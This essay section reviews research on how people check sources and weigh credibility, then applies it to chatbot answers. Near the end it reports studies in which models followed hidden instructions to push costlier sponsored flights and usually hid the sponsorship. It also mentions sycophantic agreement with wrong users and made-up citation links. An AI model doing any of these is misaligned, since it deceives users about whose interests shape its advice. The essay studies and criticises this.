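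People have some reason to trust search rankings, because search engines try to put useful pages near the top. But a ranking combines relevance, popularity and many other factors, so a high position is weak evidence of expertise and almost no evidence about conflicts of interest. Companies can also pay specialists to raise their pages in the results.

Less-skilled web users may not get as far as comparing sites. In *What do Web-Use Skill Differences Imply for Online Health Information Searches?*, researchers asked people to think aloud while they dealt with health scenarios. Less-skilled users looked for expert opinions in 3 of 30 cases. In 21 of the 30 they started from an opinion they already held, such as a dislike of medication, and in 6 they would have preferred not to search because they had made up their minds. More-skilled users searched to confirm an opinion in only 4 of 28 cases.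 They used more varied strategies and looked more often for biomedical knowledge, which is still a search for content. The samples are small, but they show that feeling sure of an answer can keep people from looking for a source.

In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew observed 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluating live websites. In one task, participants compared pages on bullying by the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that broke away from it. Both names sound official and both pages look professional. Every fact-checker judged the Academy's site more reliable, while historians often thought both were reliable and most students preferred the College's.

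The historians and students mainly stayed on the page, where they looked at the logo, the references, the domain name and the organisation's description of itself, all of which the organisation controls. The fact-checkers glanced at the page, then opened new browser tabs to search for the organisation's name and read what others had written about it before deciding whether the page was worth reading. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, because the reader moves sideways across tabs instead of down the page. Fact-checkers also tended to look over a list of search results before clicking on any of them, while many of Hargittai's students clicked the first one.

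This is the clearest case of people looking at the source before the content. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions faster than the others, who spent many minutes carefully reading pages that weren't worth the time. The historians' poor performance is surprising, since questioning sources is a large part of their job. But they are used to archival documents, where the letterhead isn't designed to fool them and close reading is often the only option.

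In the largest test of ordinary students, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021, *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*) gave online tasks to 3,446 American high school students, a sample that resembled the national student population. One task asked whether a website about climate change was a reliable source. The organisation behind it had ties to the fossil fuel industry. Students were free to leave the site and could have discovered those ties with a short search, but 96% didn't consider how the ties might affect the site's credibility. Many judged the site by its appearance, its domain name or what it said about itself.

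### Teaching people to read laterally

Lateral reading is simple enough to teach. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues trained teachers in an urban school district to give six 50-minute lessons on it in government classes. They compared 271 students in these classes with 228 in matched classes that followed the normal course. Students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging the credibility of online material. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give, because the two groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. The tests also included instructions to evaluate a site, so the results show that students could do it when asked, but not whether they would check a website at home without being prompted.

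A brief reminder can help too. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) ran two online experiments with 5,387 people in a simulated social media feed. Some participants saw a pop-up that advised them to look at other websites and not to stop at the first search results. Others could earn money for judging correctly whether a post was scientifically valid. Both led people to use these techniques more. The money improved accuracy overall, but the pop-up improved it only when people didn't know the source, perhaps because looking up a familiar source tells them little that is new.

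Untrained users seem to lack both the motivation to check sources and a good method for doing it, in proportions that probably vary a lot from person to person. If people check more when they are paid for right answers, then some of them already knew how to check but hadn't thought it worth the effort. Low motivation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the historians in Wineburg and McGrew's study tried hard and still did badly.

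When people do look up a source, it also matters whether they do so before or after searching for an answer. *Choosing Your Experts First*, a chapter in a textbook on fact-checking, advises readers to decide whose expertise they would respect before they search. For a medical question, for example, they might choose the US National Institutes of Health or the Mayo Clinic and then see what they say. The chapter warns that people who search first end up valuing the expertise of whoever agrees with them. The experiments by Collins and colleagues partly support this, since participants thought less of a source after it had said something unexpected. Readers who have chosen their experts in advance will find it harder to think less of them for giving an unwelcome answer.

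### Contradictions as a trigger

People become more curious about sources when two of them disagree, even without being taught or paid to. Braasch, Rouet and colleagues (2012), in *Readers' use of source information in text comprehension*, gave people short news stories in which two sources made either consistent or conflicting claims. Eye-tracking showed that when the claims conflicted, readers looked at the words identifying the sources more often and for longer. They also mentioned more sources when they summarised the stories and remembered more sources afterwards.

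Braasch and colleagues' explanation is that readers normally try to build one coherent picture of the situation a text describes, and they don't need to remember who said what to do that. When two claims contradict each other, the picture stops being coherent. Readers can fix this by attaching each claim to its source, because there is no contradiction in "the manufacturer says it is safe and the liver specialist says it isn't."

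In *The content-source integration model* (2014), Marc Stadtler and Rainer Bromme explain that a reader first has to notice the conflict, and may then ignore it, explain it away or try to settle it. A layperson who knows little about livers is unlikely to settle it by judging the claims themselves, which makes judging the sources more attractive. But the same reader may also fail to notice that two technical claims conflict, and so never compare the sources.

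*Multiple viewpoints increase students' attention to source features* reports that the effect also occurs outside news stories, on question-and-answer websites, where anyone can reply and contributors differ greatly in expertise.

If disagreement is what makes people notice sources, they are least likely to notice them when everything they read agrees, and that is when a hidden conflict of interest is most dangerous. Sources sometimes agree because the claim is true, but they also agree when a company fills the first page of search results with its own material. A single page that leaves out the other side has the same effect. The climate website in the Stanford assessment, for example, gave students one confident account with nothing on the page to contradict it.

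These experiments mostly show that readers pay more attention to source information already in the text. A contradiction that makes someone reread a source's name may not make them leave the page to search for it.

### Why people search more in the laboratory

People opened 98% of the source cells in Aßmann's online study, while none of the students in Hargittai's study checked an author's credentials. Students also took part in the first Erfurt trial, so the difference in participants can't explain much of such a large gap. The tasks were also very different.

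Participants using a board see a column headed "expertise", as large as the columns of arguments, so they know that they can look up expertise and that the experimenter thinks it could matter. A web user has to think of checking expertise without a prompt. The boards also had columns for arguments on both sides, so participants knew about the disagreement before they opened any cells. The reading experiments show that disagreement makes people look at sources. The nasal spray study had no such labels and, by design, no openly contradictory evidence.

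Checking a source also takes much less effort on a board than on the web. Opening a cell takes one click and always reveals something short and relevant. Aßmann's entire online questionnaire, including both boards, took people about seven minutes. On the web, a reader has to open a tab, choose search terms and judge several new pages whose own sources may need checking, and might still find nothing. As the calculations with the supplement showed, a check is worth making only if its expected benefit outweighs the effort, so a person could sensibly open every cell on a board and check almost nobody online. The ease of opening cells also makes the order of search less informative, because someone who is going to open all twelve anyway has little reason to care which comes first. Aßmann proposes charging participants for each cell or giving them less time, which experimenters have already done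 with standard boards. This would be a much better test of what people put first.

Laboratory participants probably also check more partly because the experimenter has asked them to form a judgement, whereas most people who read a web page aren't trying to evaluate it. But the students in the Stanford assessment were asked directly whether the site was reliable, and nearly all of them still missed its ties to industry, so a prompt to evaluate isn't enough if people don't know where to look. The labels and the ease of checking seem to explain more of the difference, so results from the boards are best treated as an upper limit on how much people search without help.

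### What people say they check

People say they check sources more often than they do when observed. In *How do consumers search for and appraise health information on the world wide web?* (2002), Gunther Eysenbach and Christian Köhler asked 21 internet users in focus groups how they judged the credibility of a health website. The users said they looked mainly for its source, a professional design, a scientific or official touch, the language and ease of use. Eysenbach and Köhler then watched 17 people search for answers to health questions in a usability laboratory. None of them opened an "about us" page, a disclaimer or a disclosure statement.

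Counting visits to "about us" pages may be the wrong measure. These pages are a site's own account of itself, and the fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study didn't trust them much. Someone who recognises the name of a national health agency may also have judged the source well without clicking on anything. Hargittai and colleagues found that familiar brands mattered a great deal to the students they studied, and a brand gives rough information about the source.

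But when Eysenbach and Köhler interviewed people after the search, very few had noticed or could remember which websites their answers came from. That is harder to excuse, because people who had used familiar names to decide what to believe should have been able to recall at least some of them.

The people in the focus groups may have been sincere when they said how they judge a website. They may have described what a careful person would do, or remembered the few times they had been careful. Their answers are decent evidence that people know sources matter, which fits what the Erfurt participants did when a source was one click away, but they don't reliably show how often anyone checks. The same caution applies when people report how often they click on the links in a chatbot's answer.

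## How learning about a source changes belief

People who never look up a source often learn about it anyway, because a page names its author or a friend mentions who paid for the research. How much this changes their belief depends on what they learn and whether they learn it before or after the claim. It may also depend on whether they searched for the information themselves. Psychologists have measured the effect of telling people about a source since the early 1950s, but they know much less about the effect of searching.

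### How much the source matters

Hovland and Weiss gave Yale students booklets of four short articles on controversies of the day, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. They wrote each article so that it could plausibly have come from either of two sources, and named one at the end. The submarine article was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students had rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy. Students gave their opinions on the topics five days before reading, in what looked like an unrelated survey, and again right after reading.

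The main analysis covered the 61 students who attended every session. The trusted sources produced a net shift towards the article's position in 23.0% of cases, and the distrusted ones in 6.6%. Students learned about the same number of facts from both, so they took in what they read in *Pravda* but were less likely to accept its conclusion. The effect varied a lot by topic, and on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist changed slightly more minds than *Fortune*.

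Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, combined 53 sets of data from experiments like this one, with about 4,500 participants. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' average attitudes divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). Immediately after the message, *d* between the credible-source and non-credible-source groups was 0.35 or 0.42, depending on the statistical model. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had heard the credible source would be more persuaded about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the source made no difference.

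That effect is modest, given that some experiments compared sources as different as Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. Kumkale and colleagues also excluded studies in which participants didn't see the low-credibility source as less credible, so the average comes mostly from people who noticed the difference.

Source information also affects how people judge published news. Aslett, Godel and colleagues (2021), in *Testing The Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, asked 7,274 Americans to judge popular articles within two days of publication. Some saw an article as it appeared on its website, and others saw only the text, with no source. Seeing the source made people more likely to believe articles from mainstream outlets and less likely to believe those from low-quality ones. But the people who saw the website also saw its design, so this comparison can't separate the effect of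 a publisher's reputation from the effect of how professional its page looks.

### When the source counts for more than the argument

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the best-known account of when people rely on a source. In their elaboration likelihood model, people who are able and motivated to think about an issue judge a message mainly by its arguments. People who are distracted, uninformed or uninterested use cues that are easier to process, such as the speaker's credentials.

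In a 1981 experiment, Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students that their university might introduce an extra exam that everyone would have to pass to graduate. Some students heard that this could happen the next year, and others heard that it could happen in ten years. Students who might have to take the exam responded most to the quality of the arguments. Those who would have graduated by then responded more to whether the proposal came from a commission led by a Princeton professor or from a class at a local high school.

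Kumkale and colleagues found that this pattern depends on whether people already have an opinion. The table shows the difference (*d*) between credible and non-credible sources immediately after the message and at a second test, on average about two weeks later.

| What people brought to the message | Straight after | Later |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
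| No opinion, a lot of knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| An opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| An opinion, a lot of knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Among people without an opinion, those who knew less relied significantly more on the source, but knowledge made no significant difference among people who already had an opinion. Kumkale and colleagues suggest that an existing opinion gives people a ready answer, so they don't need the speaker's credentials even if they aren't thinking hard. However, they inferred opinions and knowledge from each study's topic rather than measuring them in each person. For example, they assumed that nobody had an opinion on an invented product. These comparisons are therefore between different studies, which may differ in other ways too.

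Someone who has never heard of the herb in the sleep supplement and knows little about livers belongs in the first row, where the source matters most. This seems reasonable, since they have little else to go on, but it also means a misleading impression of the source would harm them most.

People may rely on the source even when a message offers evidence. Kuutila, Kiili and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing complexities when adult readers engage in the credibility evaluation*, had 844 people rate the credibility of short social media posts about health. The posts varied in the writer's expertise and in the evidence, which ranged from research to personal experience. The writer's expertise and the reader's prior beliefs affected the ratings most, and the quality of the evidence mattered relatively little. Readers can't easily check a one-line mention of research, just as they can't check the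 liver studies in the chatbot's answer, so giving such evidence little weight may be reasonable.

### Expertise and interests separately

Most of these experiments varied several aspects of a source's credibility at once. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) used 16 short news articles to separate the effects of expertise from those of conflicts of interest. In each article, a scientist made a claim and a second person, usually with the same title, called it debatable. The critic worked either in the relevant field or in a different one. Some critics also had a stake, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills or a commitment to a rival theory. Participants rated their belief in the original claim from 0 to 10.

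In all three samples, people believed the claim less when the critic was an expert than when the critic came from another field. The difference was 0.65 points among 105 Australian students, 0.30 among 110 people recruited online from 22 countries, and 0.46 among 105 Australian adults. Whether the critic had a stake affected belief only among the students, who believed the claim 0.39 points more when the critic had one. In the third sample, van Antwerpen and colleagues also asked how trustworthy the critic was. People rated critics with a stake about 4 out of 10 and those without one about 5, but they didn't give criticism from critics with a stake less weight when they judged the claim.

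Part of the explanation is probably that a conflict of interest was easier to miss than a lack of expertise. When asked about each critic, the Australian adults were right about expertise in an average of 13.9 of the 16 articles, and about the conflict of interest in 12.0. A reader has to work out why a job at a pill company matters, but can easily see that a microbiologist is outside their field in an article on evolutionary ecology.

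People often keep using a claim in their reasoning after someone has withdrawn or corrected it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In *Can you believe it?* (2021), Ullrich Ecker and Luke Antonio reported two experiments that varied the expertise and trustworthiness of a retraction's source. The source's trustworthiness affected how well the retraction worked, but its expertise didn't. Retractions from untrustworthy sources had no effect, and even after retractions that participants rated as highly credible, the original claim kept much of its influence.

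Both results can be right. A retraction may make people wonder about motives, because companies and politicians often deny things that are true, while a dispute between two professors looks like a question of who knows more. The experiments also differ in how plainly participants were told about the source's motives. Neither result shows that people in general care only about expertise or only about honesty.

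People can misjudge how much weight to give a source even when they are told how reliable it is. Ota, Ciston and colleagues (2026) found this in five small online experiments, reported in *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*. Participants guessed whether the correct colour was red or blue after seeing six predictions, each with the percentage of the time that its source was right. A source that is right 50% of the time gives no information here, because its likelihood ratio is 1. The researchers explained this carefully to participants, but these sources still influenced their choices as if they were moderately reliable. Participants also made too little use of sources that were usually wrong. You can learn as much from a source that is right 35% of the time as from one that is right 65% of the time, by believing the opposite of what it predicts.

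Even a perfectly clear label doesn't make people ignore a useless source. In the two experiments where researchers asked about this, participants were at least partly aware that the useless sources had influenced them.

### Learning about the source too late

Greenberg and Miller compared distrusted sources with unnamed ones in research for the US Office of Civil Defense. In one experiment in *The Effects of Low Credible Sources on Message Acceptance*, 45 members of a Michigan parent-teacher organisation read an argument for building schools underground. About half of them first read that the text came from a sales brochure by men recently indicted for unethical business practices. Their support for underground schools averaged 23.9 on a scale from 8 to 40, compared with 27.1 among those who knew nothing about the source.

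People who had no information about the source still rated its trustworthiness at 5.1 out of 7 and its competence at 5.4, apparently because the message was well written. Even among those who had read about the indictment, a third called the source "quite trustworthy."

Greenberg and Miller reasoned that people warned before a message are on their guard and resist its arguments as they read, while people warned afterwards have already taken the arguments in. Their later experiments tested this by moving the description of the source from before the message to after it. According to *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026), such research has generally found that a source affects people's judgements if they learn about it before the message but not after.

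Hey and colleagues tested 435 people in Britain. Participants read a news story about a waterworks that had shut down because of dead fish in the river. A man in the story said that a drug company had dumped toxic waste there. Later, another man said that there was no evidence for this and that the company had complied with all standards. The study described each man as either a journalist who had reported something accurately in the past or a blogger who had got something wrong. Half the participants read each description just before the man's statement. The others read it afterwards, once they had answered questions about what they thought was going on.

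Participants then spent 45 minutes on other tasks before rating statements such as one that the company should take responsibility. Those who had known about the men in advance blamed the company more when the accuser was credible, and less, by about the same amount, when the man denying the accusation was credible. Among those who learned about them later, neither man's credibility had a detectable effect. Before learning who the accuser was, this second group had believed him about as much as the first group believed the reputable journalist.

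Hey and colleagues explain this with the situation model, the picture of events that readers build from a text. People later answer questions mostly from this picture. Knowing about a source can affect the picture while readers are building it, but if they learn about the source afterwards, they would have to revise what they have already built. The participants who learned late could still tell a good source from a bad one, since they rated the bloggers much lower than the journalists when they saw the descriptions again at the end, as the other participants did.

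These results call for caution. Some participants may have forgotten the late descriptions 45 minutes later, which Hey and colleagues didn't test. The questions participants answered before learning who had made the accusation also made them think it through, which may have fixed it in their minds more firmly than ordinary reading would.

Hovland and Weiss put the source's name at the end of each article and still found a large effect. Their students may have glanced at the name first, but they also gave their opinions immediately. Some other experiments that Kumkale and colleagues analysed also found an immediate effect when the source was named after the message. In one, by Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues, the effect was 0.79 immediately and 0.11 at a later test. Hey and colleagues chose their 45-minute delay so that immediate effects would wear off. Learning about a source late therefore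 seems able to change what people say at the time, but it is less likely to change what they believe afterwards.

Learning about a source after reading its claims can still have a lasting benefit when it improves the source's reputation. In the two experiments in *Dynamic source credibility and its impacts on knowledge revision* (2024), people read texts that corrected common misconceptions, then learned that the source was more or less credible than they had thought. They raised or lowered their opinion of the source accordingly, and learning that it was highly credible could also help them give up the misconception. It may be easier to accept a correction you have already read than to discard a false claim you have already used to make sense of a story, though no experiment here compared the two directly.

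### The sleeper effect

Source information can also lose its influence over time, even when people learn it early enough. Kumkale and colleagues calculated that Oppenheimer's advantage over *Pravda* fell from 0.83 to 0.17 within four weeks. Across all the studies they combined, the average gap fell from 0.35 to 0.21.

The gap can shrink just because people lose interest in what the trusted source told them, even if they are no more persuaded by the distrusted one. In the more surprising case, which psychologists call the sleeper effect, a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time. The usual explanation, which Hovland and Weiss also gave, is that people become less likely to connect the message with the reason for doubting it. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies this to warnings on fake news. Someone who saw an article with a warning may later get the same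 article from a friend without one, and by then may have forgotten why they doubted it.

The best evidence that the link weakens is an experiment Herbert Kelman and Carl Hovland published in 1953. Three weeks after hearing a message, some participants got a reminder of who the source was. Kumkale and colleagues put the initial gap between credible and non-credible sources at 0.35. Three weeks later, it was 0.75 among people who got the reminder and 0.02 among those who didn't. People could still use their judgement of the source after three weeks, but they did so only when something brought it to mind.

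The sleeper effect doesn't always appear. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Kumkale and Albarracín found that it was stronger when the arguments were persuasive and the reason to doubt them had a strong initial effect. It was also stronger when people learned about the source after the message, and when they had been able and motivated to think about the arguments. Careful readers therefore aren't safe from the effect, because they remember good arguments well even when the source is bad.

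In *Source memory for advertisements*, people at first rated product claims as less credible when they were labeled as coming from an advertisement rather than a trustworthy product test. The label had much less influence when people were tested later.

Familiarity may explain why these claims start to seem true rather than just no longer doubtful. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Law in which participants read marketing claims attributed to either a consumer report or a television commercial. Fifteen minutes later, they judged the same claims without sources, mixed with new ones. They trusted the consumer report's claims more than the commercial's only if they remembered each claim's source. If they had forgotten it, they rated the commercial's claims as truer than new claims.

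Psychologists call this tendency to believe repeated statements the truth effect. The usual explanation is that people find familiar statements easier to process and take that ease as a sign of truth. Showing the source again doesn't remove the truth effect. In experiments by Nadarevic and colleagues, people believed statements more when the source was credible and when the statements were repeated, and the two effects were additive.

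Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2016), in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, found that weak arguments from a credible source can become more persuasive with time. They think this happens when people pay attention to the speaker instead of the arguments, then later remember that someone credible was in favour and rebuild their opinion from that.

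### Belief after a search

People who look up a source's credentials themselves might take them more seriously than people who are shown them, because finding them took effort. For the same reason, they might also trust their own conclusion too much. Testing this requires giving two groups the same information but making only one group search for it.

In the first Erfurt trial of the information board, students' beliefs changed on some of the topics after they searched the board. They had read arguments as well as facts about the sources, and either could have changed their minds, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of learning about a source. With only 29 students and changes on only some topics, it is weak evidence that reading a board changes beliefs. It provides no evidence about what searching adds, because no group read the same cards without choosing them.

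A better design would pair each searcher with a second person who sees only the cards the searcher opened, in the same order. Any difference between the two would come from having searched. Comparing people who choose to check a source with people who don't is no substitute, because those who check may have been more suspicious from the start.

Aslett and colleagues asked 3,006 Americans to judge popular news articles from the previous two days. They randomly assigned about half of them to search online first for evidence about the story, rather than about its publisher. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. Searching made people more likely to believe both true articles and false or misleading ones, by roughly the same amount.

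Aslett and colleagues attribute this to what Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd call data voids, search terms that bring up little or nothing reliable. Suppose a website invents a story this morning. Reliable outlets have no reason to report something that didn't happen, and fact-checkers need time to investigate. Someone who searches for the story's distinctive phrases will mostly find sites that have copied it, so several pages seem to agree even though they all go back to one source.

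*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, a later version of the research published in *Nature* in 2024, reported across five experiments that searching online to evaluate false news increased belief in it. The researchers also recorded participants' search results, and the increase was concentrated among people whose search engine returned lower-quality results, which supports the data-void explanation. The evidence that searching increased belief in true stories from mainstream outlets was less consistent.

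Participants looked for more about the story, whereas lateral readers look into the site that published it, so these findings don't show that checking a source backfires. A made-up story may be too new for anyone to have debunked it, but its publisher has often existed long enough to have a reputation. The pop-up that Panizza and colleagues tested did help people with unfamiliar sources. What people search for and how they choose among the results seem to matter more than whether they search.

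### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Advisers sometimes disclose their conflicts of interest. Doctors may have to declare payments from drug companies, and financial advisers may have to declare their commissions. Disclosure is meant to let patients and clients discount the advice, but this works only if they discount it enough and the adviser doesn't change the advice in response.

In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested both assumptions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Some participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Others, who could examine the jar closely, advised them. The estimators earned more for accurate answers. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Only some of the estimators learned about this arrangement.

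Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16.50 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than estimators who didn't know their adviser had a conflict.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may give a higher figure because they expect the client to discount it, and they may feel freer to exaggerate once the client has had fair warning. The estimators knew that the figure was too high but not by how much, and it is hard to ignore a number once you have heard it. The bias-and-expertise model treats the strength of a source's bias as fixed, so it can't represent an adviser who becomes more biased because the listener knows about the bias.

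In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found across six experiments that people who learned from their adviser about a conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing advice from someone who has admitted to earning a commission can look like accusing them of dishonesty or denying them the money. People felt less of this pressure if they heard about the conflict from someone else, could decide in private, or had a chance to change their minds later. A disclosure can therefore appear to work when researchers measure trust, even if clients go on to take advice they don't believe.

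Later studies found that disclosure can help under some conditions. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reported that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest were more likely to refuse it if they would have to disclose it, because refusing let them tell clients they had none. A 2019 paper by Sah found that disclosure could also make advice less biased where professional norms put the client first, because it reminded advisers of those norms. The coin-jar advisers had no profession, no reputation to protect and no way to refuse the conflict, so their behaviour is a better guide to one-off sales between strangers than to doctors who see the same patients repeatedly.

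## What the source of an AI answer is

A financial adviser who declares a commission is one person with one financial interest. By contrast, the linked pages, the model, the developer, the deployer and the user's own question all shaped the chatbot's answer about the sleep supplement, and any of them could have introduced an error or a slant.

### The layers behind an answer

Expertise and conflicts of interest mean something different at each layer, and users can see some layers much better than others.

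| Layer | Expertise | Conflict of interest | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited documents | The author knows the subject | The author gains if readers believe the claim | A name and a link, if the answer has links |
| Model | Its answers to this kind of question are usually right | A lean towards some answers whatever the facts are | At most the model's name, since a lean shows only across many answers |
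| Developer | The company can train a model to be accurate and can test whether it is | The company earns more from answers that please users or favour its products | The company's name, but little about the training |
| Deployer | The organisation knows the subject well enough to choose good instructions and documents | The organisation sells something the answer could promote | The brand, but not the hidden instructions |
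| User | They know enough to ask a good question | They want a particular answer | Their own wording, though they may not notice its slant |

People can judge the cited documents as they would any web page. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), chatbot users associated credibility with a document's reputation and its type, such as a government website or a research paper. Several also remembered links that didn't open or that the system had made up. A link is part of the model's output, so it can be wrong like any other part.

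An answer without links also depends on documents, because the model learned from them, but the user can't tell which ones. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training preserves general patterns in what people say better than it preserves who said it. A model could then repeat the manufacturer's claim without any sign that it came from the manufacturer, much as people in the sleeper-effect experiments remembered a message but forgot its source.

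A developer can determine a specific sentence that a chatbot says. Chatbots usually deny being conscious when people ask them. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, found that this denial was almost absent from the huge body of text the models learned from first, but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers used later. A user who takes the denial as the model's own report about itself, or as the consensus of the internet, is mistaken about its source.

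The reputation of the organisation that deploys an AI system can affect how much people trust its answers. Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, surveyed 526 students and employees at a German university whose chatbot was a customised version of a ready-made model. The 116 who used both this chatbot and ChatGPT trusted the university's more and thought it made things up less often. They may have been right, but the survey did not measure the accuracy of either system.

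Deployers can also earn money from ads shown with an answer. According to company documents reviewed in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), Google can show ads above or below the AI summaries in its search results, and in some markets within them, while Microsoft keeps ads separate from Copilot's answers. Unlike a separate ad, an instruction to the AI system to favour an advertiser isn't visible to users.

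The user's wording can affect an answer as much as the deployer's instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) stopped twelve models from favouring sponsored products, except when the sponsored product was harmful. Wording can also make an answer worse. Asking why the supplement is safe suggests that it is, and models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

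### Which layer people treat as the source

Online information often passed through several sources before chatbots existed. Lucassen (2013), in *Trust in Online Information*, gives the example of a blog post about a news story largely based on a Wikipedia article, and asks who is responsible for its credibility. He cites research that found people who weren't very involved in a topic mainly considered the source nearest to them. Solomon and Wash, in *Understanding User Source Orientation*, argue that people attend to only some of the programmers, companies, advertisers and other users who affect what appears on a screen, because nobody could attend to them all.

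Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people are thinking of the programmer when they respond socially to a computer. In their first study, they gave all participants the same interaction with a computer, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others with its programmers. If people normally think of the programmer, this should have made no difference, but the two groups responded differently. A second study, which replaced the programmer with another unseen person, also found a difference. Sundar and Nass conclude that people treat the computer itself as the source.

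The experiments are 25 years old, and they measured social responses, not judgements about who profits from an answer. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that this line of research typically used computers that followed fixed rules in a single session, while today's chatbots adapt to each user. A fluent chatbot with a name probably makes it even easier to forget the programmer. Hannig's survey suggests that people consider the deployer's brand, at least when it is their own university. But someone who thinks of the chatbot as the source will look for the chatbot's own financial stake in the answer, which it doesn't have.

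### Whether an AI system can testify or have interests

Many philosophers would say that a chatbot can't be a source in the way a witness is. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three reasons for this in the literature. First, a witness intends to tell you something, and a machine has no intentions. Second, we hold a witness responsible for a falsehood, but when a computer gives a wrong answer, we blame the programmer or the user. Third, we can trust a witness in the full sense, which means the witness could betray us, but we only rely on a machine and are disappointed when it breaks.

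In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) develop the point about responsibility by arguing that only something its listeners can sanction can make assertions. For this, listeners must keep track of its credibility, it must be sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for it. They describe a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. The thermometer responds to its reputation but doesn't care about it, and it seems odd to say that it asserts anything. They think current chatbots are in the same position, because a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, to have interests.

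Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think this is too strict. Developers tune chatbots to give true answers, and chatbots defend their statements, retract them under criticism and distinguish facts from stories. Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day. She meets only some of the conditions for assertion, and they call such cases proto-assertion.

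Others hold that the chatbot speaks for somebody else, like a child who asks a shopkeeper for flour on her father's behalf. Williams and Bayne reply that a general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody in the father's role, because no person decided on the particular sentence. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also argues that treating chatbots as their owners' proxies leaves a gap in responsibility.

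People can still learn from a machine that doesn't testify. Freiman notes that Elizabeth Fricker calls automated station announcements "fake testimony" but accepts that a traveller who learns they are automated still has good reason to believe them. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that a speaker's intentions may not affect how listeners get knowledge from what they hear. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) holds that chatbot outputs have meaning only within a game of make-believe, but allows that we can learn from them, as we do from scientific instruments.

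If a machine can inform people without intending to, it can also mislead them without intending to. A slimming club could set its bathroom scales to read two kilos light, and every reading would favour the club even though scales have no intentions or interests. Similarly, training can push a model towards answers that users like, and a deployer's instructions can push it towards a product. Payments give companies a reason to do both. Young and de-Wit's measure of bias covers such cases because it doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind.

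Users have reason to discount an AI system's answer if a person or company with an interest in it can influence the output. They don't first have to settle the serious question of whether AI systems have interests of their own.

### A hidden instruction and an unsupported citation

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 language models to help customers book flights. Hidden instructions suggested that the model favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission. Each model had to recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Both models are older than today's best.

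In a second experiment, customers asked for a particular flight that had no sponsor. When models mentioned a sponsored alternative, they didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so checking those facts wouldn't have revealed the conflict of interest.

The likelihood ratio shows how much such an instruction matters. Suppose a sponsored flight has an even chance of being the better buy, and a model always recommends it when it is. If the model also recommends it 83% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 1 divided by 0.83, or 1.2, and a recommendation raises the probability that the flight is the better buy from 0.50 to only 0.55. If the model recommends it only 28% of the time when it isn't, the probability rises to 0.78. A customer who doesn't know about the instruction can't make this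 adjustment, and the model's lack of intent to deceive doesn't help them.

Now suppose the chatbot's sentence about the liver links to a national health agency, but the agency's page doesn't mention the liver. The agency has expertise and nothing to sell. A user who trusts the sentence because of the link has judged the agency correctly but mistaken it for the source of the sentence, which the model wrote. This mistake is easy to make because people trust a chatbot's answer more when it has citations, as *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found.

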